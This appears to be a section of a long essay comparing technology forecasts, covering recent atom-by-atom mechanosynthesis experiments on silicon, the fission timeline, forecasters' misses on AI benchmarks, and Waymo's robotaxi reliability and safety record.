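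Laboratory work on diamond met difficulties at a more basic stage. Experimenters use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a surface by passing a tiny current between the surface and a sharp tip. When the tip loses its atomic arrangement, diamond is too hard to restore it on, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample and then return. Good diamond surfaces also take a lot of work to prepare, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200 °C with an electric current routinely leaves it clean and flat.

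The most important recent experiments therefore use silicon. They come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers now include Freitas and Merkle. Experimenters rarely know how the atoms at the end of a tip are arranged, so Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, swapped the roles of the probe and the surface. They made the probe a flat silicon crystal and scattered tall, pointed molecules on the surface below it. Each molecule acts as a tip that images the probe, and the probe becomes the surface to build on.

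The same molecules serve as tools. Each has two carbon atoms at the top, capped by an iodine atom. The operators raise the voltage to remove the cap, which leaves a highly reactive end. They line this end up with a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe, set the voltage to zero, push the two surfaces together until a bond forms, and pull them apart. The molecule took the single intended hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

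In May 2026 the company's researchers reported adding atoms as well. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to create a reactive site, then pressed a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms against the site and left the pair there. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They placed nine pairs (18 carbon atoms) in an X, and stacked one pair on top of another to make a four-carbon chain.

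Building two such chains side by side took four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. If the steps are independent, about 70% of attempts would complete all four. At 93% per step, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Error correction could improve those odds, as it did for the disk puzzle, but only if the operators can detect and undo a mistake.

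The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the tool's reliability depends on preparing the site. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating, the same tool left its carbon pair in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). In many of the other attempts, it pulled out a silicon atom. Because the outcomes were so uncertain, the researchers could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row.

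They then redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, so that it would hold on to its carbon pair. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 recorded attempts, though that sample is too small to rule out a failure rate of around 2%. They used it to carve an L-shape of about ten atoms, and in one case to remove a stray atom left behind by an earlier step, a first small instance of error correction.

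So dry, mechanical chemistry in a vacuum is possible, which is strong evidence against Smalley's "never". His remark about the short list has held up better. The successful reactions so far move hydrogen, silicon and pairs of carbon atoms, mostly at 4 kelvin, and the operators take an image after each small movement of the probe, so the work is far slower than a million operations a second. Calculation alone was also sometimes a poor guide. In Cowie and colleagues' experiment, a simple comparison of bond strengths found the two competing bonds almost equal and slightly favoured the wrong outcome, though a fuller simulation reproduced the right one.

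These are preprints from a company that wants to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues say their data are not public. The researchers identify their products largely by comparing microscope images with simulated ones. Even if every result holds up, the results show only that individual steps of assembly are possible, 40 years after *Engines*. The microscope that performs those steps fills part of a laboratory, and nobody has used the steps to make a working part for another machine.

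Other kinds of nanotechnology have advanced further by different means. Ned Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology, in which researchers write DNA sequences that fold and join into planned shapes. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular motors. The messenger-RNA vaccines against Covid-19 reach cells inside lipid nanoparticles, which are fatty capsules that assemble themselves. In all of these, the designers choose molecules that will arrange themselves in a liquid instead of placing each one with a mechanical arm.

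### Why assemblers did not arrive

Richard Jones, a physicist who has followed the subject since the early 2000s, sorts the explanations into political, practical and conceptual ones in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*. The political explanation, popular with Drexler's supporters, is that a conservative scientific establishment feared disruption and steered funding to ordinary materials science.

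There is some truth in this. The New Atlantis claimed in 2004 that when American lawmakers discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology, they believed they were investing in Drexler's vision. Smalley, a leading advocate of a national research programme, worried that talk of dangerous self-copying robots would weaken public support for the field. Researchers therefore had a motive to welcome the enthusiasm for nanotechnology while distancing themselves from the assembler.

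Jones doesn't think it explains much. He says senior scientists have influence, but proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to make a career. The quarrel was also largely American, and the United States did not dominate nanotechnology even then. He asks why China has not built assemblers if they were easy to build.

Some of Drexler's sympathizers offer a better version of the political explanation, one that doesn't involve suppression. They argue that *Engines* assumed at least one government could still run a project like the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and that by the 1970s none could. Private investors were no substitute because they would have had to wait perhaps 10 to 20 years for a return. The first assemblers would also mostly have helped people build better ones, so the pioneers might not have kept the profits. Academic researchers win recognition for discoveries, so they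 have less reason to spend decades integrating parts into one machine. Drexler made a similar complaint in his letters to Smalley, saying that uncoordinated science projects could not achieve a systems engineering goal.

Jones's question about China is a weaker reply to this version, since Chinese investors and officials also prefer projects that pay off. The Ottawa work also gives this version some support. A company with a dedicated team and money from the Canadian government did what scattered academic groups had not, and the main 2026 paper has more than 40 authors. But the Ottawa work fits the practical explanation just as well, because all those people, with 2020s equipment, have reached a few dozen atoms at most. It is hard to believe that a crash programme in 1990 would have produced a desktop factory by 2016.

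The practical explanation is that the theorists underestimated the difficulty. Jones listed six obstacles in 2005 and says there has been little progress on them since. His essay doesn't discuss the Ottawa experiments, which are some progress, but only on making individual bonds and not on the motors, conveyors and bearings of Drexler's factory.

Jones gives most weight to the conceptual explanation, that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. At the scale of a cell, random thermal motion jostles everything, surfaces stick strongly, and water is so viscous that momentum hardly matters. Cells exploit these conditions, with parts that find each other by drifting and machines that work by changing shape. Drexler's designs instead use rigid parts and conveyors like those in a large factory, and are meant to suppress the jostling.

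The success of DNA nanotechnology and lipid nanoparticles supports Jones, but it doesn't show that the rigid approach is impossible. Engineers can cool a machine and keep it in a vacuum, as the Ottawa researchers do. That makes each operation slow and expensive, which rules out producing cheap goods but is a much less serious problem for uses such as building a small quantum device. The practical and conceptual explanations are therefore hard to separate, because engineers can spend decades running into seemingly temporary obstacles whether the design is flawed or sound but very difficult to build.

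### How far the comparison with AI holds

Supporters of both technologies have appealed to an existence proof, a case in nature which shows that something can exist. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complex things to order, and human brains show that a physical system can be generally intelligent. Such a proof is a good answer to the claim that a technology can never be built, but it doesn't help predict when it will be. Ribosomes have existed for over three billion years and were as good a proof in 1886 as in 1986, so they give no reason to expect molecular nanotechnology in 2016 rather than 2116, and the same reasoning applies to brains and AI.

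An existence proof also shows only that the kind of system that exists is possible. Ribosomes build protein in water, which is little evidence that machines could build diamond in a vacuum. Likewise, the brain doesn't show that training a model on text and then on tasks will lead to AGI. AI forecasters are in a better position, though, because they can test existing systems on the jobs in question instead of arguing from the brain.

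Drexler's theory was far ahead of experiment. His 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, describes factories whose simplest operations nobody could perform at the time. In AI today, practice is mostly ahead of theory. Claims about machines far beyond today's, such as an AI that redesigns itself within days, resemble Drexler's work more closely because they also rest on reasoning about systems that nobody has built.

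In both fields, growth would also feed itself, because assemblers would build assemblers and AI would speed up AI research. But an assembler has to make all of its own parts before this growth can begin. Ordinary factories avoid this requirement because people fill the gaps between the machines, which nobody can do by hand at the scale of molecules. AI research has no such threshold, since a program that does a tenth of a researcher's work already saves some time. The feedback can start weakly and remain weak if the other nine-tenths of the work limits the pace of research.

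As with fusion, the biggest difference from AI is that assemblers had no useful intermediate products. A machine that places 18 atoms has no customers outside research. The history of nanotechnology suggests that this matters, because the branch that reached the public had uses along the way. Lipid nanoparticles began as a way to carry drugs to tumours, which led to a few applications, and that line of research was ready when vaccine makers needed it.

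No one had a measured trend in assembly to extrapolate, either. Hanson had to guess how far the field had come, and Drexler borrowed a trend from miniaturization. AI researchers do have long series of measurements, which make a forecast easier to check and correct. But a forecast based on measurements can still be about the wrong thing, as Drexler's use of miniaturization shows.

Kurzweil's book allows a rough comparison because he dated both technologies in it, expecting nanotechnology around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. The nanotechnology forecast has failed. The AI forecast is not yet due, but even Jones says that no one can doubt the huge progress in AI over those twenty years. Two forecasts by one man are weak evidence, but they suggest that the failure of assemblers shouldn't count heavily against AI dates based on working products and measurements, though it counts for more against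 dates based on what physics permits.

Kurzweil predicted that full nanotechnology would arrive a few years before superhuman AI. Silicon Valley's optimists now expect AGI to come first and quickly work out how to build assemblers. Jones replies that this would be plausible if politics had caused the delay, but that it isn't clear AI will help if the design takes the wrong lessons from biology.

His reply does not address the practical explanation. If that explanation is right, AI could help a lot by searching for better molecular tools. The Ottawa researchers showed how much a better tool can matter when they changed a single core atom. Even if Jones is right about the concept, a capable AI might discover that too and design something closer to a cell, which could be a powerful nanotechnology even though it would not be Drexler's.

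Either way, someone has to do the experiments. Suppose half the project's time is spent on thinking and design, and half on preparing surfaces, cooling microscopes and taking images. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double the speed. To go much faster, it would have to run many microscopes in parallel or predict the results well enough to skip most of the experiments. Predicting the results would require very accurate chemistry calculations when two bonds are as evenly matched as the ones in Ottawa.

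## Nuclear fission and mathematics benchmarks: results that came sooner than forecast

Fusion power and molecular nanotechnology both missed the dates their supporters predicted, and a forecast whose reference class contains only such cases will always predict delay. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, is the best-known example of a technology that arrived sooner than experts expected. Leading physicists dismissed atomic power a few years before the first reactor worked. Several recent AI results in mathematics and programming also came early, and forecasters had written down probabilities for them that can be checked.

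### Atomic energy from 1933 to 1942

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting useful energy from atoms were "moonshine". How wrong he was depends on which record of the speech is right. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version limited to the means and knowledge then available. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a news agency report, has no such limit, and a 1939 biography quotes him as saying that commercial use is "not likely ever" to be possible. Commercial use became possible within 25 years, so the biography's version was wrong, but the first version was true when he said it.

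He had good reasons for the remark. In 1932 two physicists in his laboratory, John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million split an atom. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experiment returned about a six-millionth of the energy in the beam. Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011) compares this to fueling an engine with antimatter made at CERN, and calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context.

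The history of the subject also supported Rutherford's view. In 1900 an American chemist had wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and newspapers later claimed that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world. After three decades of such promises, radium had been used in luminous watch dials and some medical treatments, but not to generate power. In 1936 Niels Bohr, another leading physicist, said that the more physicists learned, the more remote practical atomic energy seemed.

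The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in London and disagreed. As he later told it, he was crossing a street when he thought of a chain reaction. If an element absorbed one neutron (an uncharged particle from the nucleus) and released two, each of those could trigger another reaction, and in a large enough lump the process would keep itself going. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

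Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, most of the patent describes a device that would not work. One proposed chain relied on pairs of bound neutrons that nobody had observed, and each reaction would have triggered only one more. Another would have multiplied the neutrons but used up energy. The blog concludes that dismissing Szilard was reasonable at the time, though his thinking prepared him to see what fission meant when others discovered it.

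Szilard thought £2,000 would pay for testing all 92 known elements, but he couldn't interest other physicists. The money might not have helped much. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was already firing neutrons at uranium and splitting some of the atoms without realizing it. For about four years, leading laboratories mostly mistook the products for new, heavier elements.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electronvolts. In April 1939, a French team reported that each split released about 3.5 neutrons, so a chain reaction looked possible.

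According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists in 1939 still thought that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation. Bohr said that a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. He was closer on the cost, which came to about $2 billion, but he underestimated a government's willingness to pay it. Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, on 2 December 1942, four years after the discovery of fission and nine years after Rutherford's speech. The first atomic bombs followed in 1945.

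Badash and colleagues attribute the failed forecasts to the lack of a known route. Even the optimists mostly hoped to make existing processes more efficient, and hardly anyone considered that a nucleus might break into large pieces. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that all anyone needed was a neutron reaction that released more neutrons, but he didn't know whether such a reaction existed or when someone would find it.

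This is a problem for the argument that AGI must be far away because it needs a breakthrough nobody can describe. The breakthrough may come next year. But people remember fission because the discovery it needed was made, and many more technologies still lack theirs.

### From the first reactor to commercial electricity

Practical use took longer. An experimental reactor in Idaho lit four 200-watt bulbs in December 1951, nine years after the first reactor ran in Chicago. A 5-megawatt plant at Obninsk, in the Soviet Union, joined the grid in June 1954. Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which the US regulator describes as the first full-scale plant devoted exclusively to peacetime use, entered service with a utility company in May 1958. That was more than 15 years after the first reactor, about as long as the lithium-ion battery took to go from first working cell to commercial sale. World nuclear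 capacity reached 100 gigawatts only in the late 1970s.

Part of the delay between the Chicago reactor and atomic electricity was a choice, since the wartime project was meant to build a bomb and had little use for electricity. The war also shortened the earlier stage, from the discovery of fission to the reactor, by supplying money that no peacetime laboratory could have raised. Both intervals are therefore unusual, and neither can be used to estimate how long AI will take. Still, a forecaster who was astonished by the reactor and expected atomic electricity within another four years would have been badly wrong.

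### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier tournaments. They stopped updating their AI forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up those forecasts with the institute.

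The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
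| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All four of these results happened, including one that the superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance. The results weren't independent, because better language models raise all four scores together. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. Even allowing for the dependence, their figures imply a chance of at most 2.3%. The forecasts were therefore poor, though all four errors may come from a single mistake about language models.

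The same forecasters were too optimistic about other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Since they overestimated progress on industrial plant that companies had to build, general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated software that developers could test within hours.

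Some forecasts made after ChatGPT's release were still too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

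The organizers change the problems over time, and the 33% score was for the set from the third quarter of 2025, so later sets could produce lower scores. The forecasting question counts the best result, however, so its answer can't now fall below 33%. According to a comment under the post, the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, chance alone could easily move the score by ten percentage points. The experts' forecast was too low, but "five years early" is too precise a measure of how far off it was.

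### Why some forecasters did better

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score at the time of the forecasts was 2% before OpenAI's o3 model and 24% after it. The median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on a set of machine-learning research tasks, and too high on a test of fixing real software faults, where they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%. Their one large underestimate was in cybersecurity contests, where they expected 62% and the best system scored 82%.

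These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They had also seen two more years of rapid progress than the 2022 participants, and were forecasting only one year ahead. Their success suggests that benchmark scores are fairly predictable over a year for people who take the recent trend seriously, though it doesn't show that these forecasters would have done better in 2022. Epoch AI's review of the written explanations also supports relying on the recent trend, since some of those who guessed low on cybersecurity had argued from the difficulty of the contests instead of extending the existing trend.

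One team in the 2022 tournament described its main disagreement in similar terms. Some members projected from the latest models, while others pointed to about 75 years of AI predictions that had been too optimistic. They were discussing when advanced AI would arrive, but relying on that history could easily lower forecasts of next year's benchmark scores too. For benchmarks, it was the wrong reference class, because AI's earlier disappointments came from methods that mostly did not improve when researchers added more computing power, whereas language models did.

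A new method can also change a trend, as happened with fission. When the tournament closed, few forecasters could have known how much models would gain from training to reason at length before answering. Nobody can say how much of the forecasting error came from underestimating a visible trend and how much came from not anticipating this method.

### Why mathematics and contests are favourable ground

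A computer can check many mathematical answers and programs with very little computation. Developers can therefore have a model attempt a problem thousands of times during training, use software to mark each attempt, and adjust the model to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. When the system is in use, it can also produce many candidate answers and discard the ones that fail the check.

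Discarding failed attempts greatly raises the chance of finding a proof. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system that is right only 10% of the time therefore has an 88% chance of finding a proof in 20 attempts. When 20 jobs must all go well, even a system that is right 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of success.

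Mathematics has many tasks for the first kind of system. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's review of predictions for the year, reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, after every system had failed the hardest problem in 2025. It also reports that AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions within a few months, and that formal proof checkers (programs that verify every logical step) confirmed their proofs or counterexamples. But no program can check whether an explanation is clear, and when the reviewer raised the agents' results online, several people doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write a publishable paper.

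### Jobs where every attempt counts

The advantage depends on how good the check is. Suppose a system is right in 10% of its attempts, and a human reviewer accepts all the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the reviewer accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted work is wrong. If the system is right 90% of the time, the same reviewer accepts 900 right answers and 5 wrong ones, an error rate of about 0.6%. When a check lets wrong answers through, repeated attempts are a poor substitute for a reliable system.

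Some valuable work does resemble a contest, such as finding weaknesses in software. An attacker needs to find only one weakness and can usually test whether it works, while a defender has to stop every attack. The same improvement in AI could therefore make an attacker's tool practical years before a defender can leave a similar tool unattended.

Most jobs are messier than achieving nuclear fission or solving benchmark mathematics problems. Epoch AI notes that even the benchmark designed to track AI research uses "clean" tasks with quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A high score on that benchmark doesn't show that AI can automate research. In the survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, so their accuracy doesn't tell us which group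 to believe about AGI.

Revenue is the best evidence that benchmark gains carry over to practical use. The median forecaster in the same survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the systems more useful than even these optimists had expected. But revenue doesn't show how much of the work somebody checks. A programmer who pays for five versions of a function and keeps the one that passes the tests benefits from being able to discard bad attempts, as AI does in mathematics. A bus driver or a nurse giving an injection can't discard a bad attempt, so the speed of progress on FrontierMath is weak evidence of when AI will be ready for jobs like these.

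## Self-driving cars: from demonstration to service

Driving is one of the jobs in which a failure on any attempt matters. Engineers have demonstrated self-driving vehicles for about 40 years, companies have predicted many dates for their arrival, and people can now pay for a ride in one. Their history shows how long each stage of development took for an AI system that has to work in public.

### From a truck in 1986 to half a million rides a week

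Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, according to an October 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later held three races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entrant covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and six completed a mock city course with other traffic in 2007. Google hired some of the competitors and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo. In about 2014 Karpathy had a perfect drive around Palo Alto in one of the project's cars, and he thought the technology was very close.

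Ford said in 2016 that by 2021 it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), lists 20 forecasts that executives had made by about 2017. By his reckoning, none of the 18 that had fallen due had come true. More recently, in October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company's taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. By November he was promising only to double a fleet that had started at 30.

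Waymo has been more careful with dates. It opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and has offered them in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*. Its main rival, General Motors' Cruise, also ran a regular service in San Francisco. One of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company was not entirely open about the incident. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

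Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. At that rate, weekly rides doubled roughly every seven months. The company now has nearly 4,000 cars in 15 US metropolitan areas.

### Brooks's predictions and the people behind the cars

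On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated forecasts of his own, which many readers thought very pessimistic. Five of them concern driverless taxi services, including these three:

| Brooks's forecast for the United States | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day | 2021 | Brooks gives no credit, because remote staff help the cars |
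| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas |
| Driverless taxis in one major city, stopping anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Brooks agrees that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks like this, but gives no full credit |

A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event happens sooner. If driverless taxis had never worked, all of Brooks's forecasts about them would have been correct. His record can therefore show only whether he was too pessimistic. His forecast for 2032 matters most because Waymo began offering a very similar service about eight years before then.

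Brooks does not count this as a miss. In 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where a company appears to have delivered what it promised but relies on people the public doesn't see. When a Waymo's software can't determine how to proceed, the car can contact a remote worker, who looks at its camera images and gives it instructions. Brooks says companies don't publish how often this happens, but that it is believed to be every few miles.

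That looks too strict. In 2018 Brooks made a forecast about a driverless taxi that could stop anywhere, and he compared it with what Uber and Lyft already did. He didn't mention remote help, and the remote workers give the car high-level instructions instead of steering it. Brooks replies that in 2018 everyone understood a self-driving car to be one that needed no further human input. He adds that Waymo still chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his house. These complaints are fair, but someone who relied on his forecast in 2018 would have been badly surprised by the service in San Francisco in 2024.

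His argument about cost is stronger. A taxi company removes the driver to save on labour, so he expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business makes money. If each car needs one minute of help an hour, a fleet of 1,000 needs about 17 people answering requests at any moment, instead of 1,000 drivers. If each car needs 12 minutes an hour, the fleet needs 200 people, and it needs them immediately if the extra requests all come at once.

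On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests formed a backlog. Waiting cars blocked junctions until the company paused the service. Remote help costs little as long as the cars need it at different times.

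### The march of nines

Karpathy attributed the long delay between his 2014 ride and a real service to a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he told Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and a service needs several more.

If each nine takes an amount of work W, the failure rate after total work w is 10^(−w/W). It therefore falls exponentially as work continues, so the pattern is more encouraging than it sounds. Karpathy guessed that his team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, the failure rate would have halved every six to nine months.

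The formula also helps explain why a decade was not enough for some companies. Patel gives the human average as one mistake every 400,000 miles. If an early system makes a serious mistake every 10 miles, engineers would have to reduce mistakes by a factor of 40,000, or about 4.6 nines, to match human drivers. At Karpathy's pace, that would take roughly 8 to 12 years.

The claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is one engineer's impression, not a measured law, and he was vague about what he was counting. Later nines may take more work, because engineers have to drive ten times as far to find as many examples of a failure that is ten times rarer. But larger fleets and better simulators make later nines easier to reach. A company can also do the same work faster by spending more, so we can't use the formula to predict dates without knowing how fast the work is going.

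Within about three months of the interview, Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents, though not, as far as the reports show, about cars. In October he had expected a "decade of agents". He later said that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, as The Decoder reported, and that he now did most of his coding in English. He still thought they needed human direction and oversight. His change of view doesn't contradict the march of nines, because an assistant whose work somebody checks can be useful after one or two nines. But it suggests that experience with cars can make people too pessimistic about tools that need less reliability.

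### How many miles would prove that the cars are safe?

Even if engineers make self-driving cars reliable enough, they may have trouble proving it. The research institute RAND published the best-known calculation in 2016, using an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet has a death rate of r per mile, and deaths occur independently, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This probability falls to 5% when rn is about 3.0, which at the American rate takes about 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

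A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, showing that it is safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, because the test has to distinguish about 43 deaths from an expected 54.

In the march of nines, each additional nine of reliability may take the same amount of engineering work, but proving it requires ten times as many failure-free miles as proving the one before.

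By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven just over 270 million miles without a driver. That is almost exactly the distance in RAND's test, but the test requires driving it without a death. The calculation also assumes that the driving system stays the same, whereas Waymo keeps updating its software and has introduced a new generation of the system. If an update makes the cars better at most things and worse at one, the record from earlier miles will overstate how well they do that one thing.

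### Crash records compared with human drivers

Researchers avoid the need for billions of miles of driving by counting events that are more common than deaths. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organization, published an independent comparison. It started with 736 crash reports that companies sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, between July 2021 and December 2024. Many described bumps too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only the crashes that a person would probably have reported.

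That left 22% of the total, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, according to Carrier Management (2026). Those cars had covered about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years had 4.06 crashes per million miles, based on 222 billion miles of driving. The Waymo rate was 68% lower. For crashes with injuries, it was 81% lower, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

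Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, which is still far below the human rate. Misjudgement could explain the gap only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 Waymo crashes. But the data end in 2024, before Waymo drove passengers on freeways or served most of its present cities. Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). That result presumably comes from few miles, since Waymo opened its public service there only in 2025. According to the abstract of the study itself, *Rise of the machines*, researchers can't keep reading every report as fleets grow.

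Waymo's own analysis of the 270 million miles its cars drove to June 2026 finds 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, regardless of who was at fault. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three crashes for Waymo's cars and about 58 for human drivers. Chance can hardly explain so large a difference, but with so few Waymo crashes the exact percentage could easily change. An earlier edition of the analysis used human benchmarks for surface streets, so it offered little evidence about freeways.

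The record can also look better or worse depending on the measure. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymos tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025, but the company's crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023. Residents may care more about the number of crashes, but only the rate shows whether the cars are getting better at driving.

### Driving only where the system works

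Waymo got to this point by limiting the conditions in which its cars drive, which engineers call the operational design domain. The cars keep to urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In a new city, the company begins with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads. When it opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, it let riders in gradually, although tens of thousands had signed up.

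Weather and speed have also limited service. Cruise used to stop its cars at any hint of fog, which is common in San Francisco. In January 2026 Brooks noted that Waymo had not said when it might operate in cities with heavy snow. Waymo now serves Denver, and in May it launched a new vehicle better equipped for extreme weather. It began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, five years after its first public driverless rides near Phoenix.

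Waymo also pays people to deal with problems the car can't solve. Through an app called Honk, it offers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. With these workers and remote help, many failures delay the trip by a few minutes instead of ruining it. On a long trip, a way to recover from a failed step can help as much as several years of work on making each step more reliable.

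The limits create problems, because a car can reach the edge of its domain with traffic behind it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* relays a rider's account of a Waymo in Miami that braked hard after construction forced it to the boundary of its permitted area. The car blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes, until a truck towed it away. When the software can't resolve a situation, stopping is sensible on a quiet street but can be dangerous on a freeway.

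### Floods, fireworks and closed lanes

In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo has also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over software that led some of them into standing water. Floods are rare and can look much like common puddles until a car is in the water.

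After more than 100,000 people watched Fourth of July fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront, Waymos blocked junctions and held some of them up for over three hours as they tried to go home. At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire, according to a New York Times report cited in Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. The industry calls such situations "edge cases", but an official at the federal regulator, writing that month about cars that get in the way of ambulances and fire engines, said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme" cases.

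Events that are rare for one driver are frequent across a large fleet. Waymo's totals for March and June 2026 imply that its cars drive about 550,000 miles a day, roughly what an average American drives in 40 years. Something that happens to a typical driver once in a lifetime will therefore happen somewhere in Waymo's fleet every day or two.

Closed freeway lanes have been the most persistent problem. Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, describes the early incidents: one involving a single car on 11 April, five similar events in Phoenix on 19 April, and one on 18 May in which seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software either failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles to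 change the software, and resumed the rides in July.

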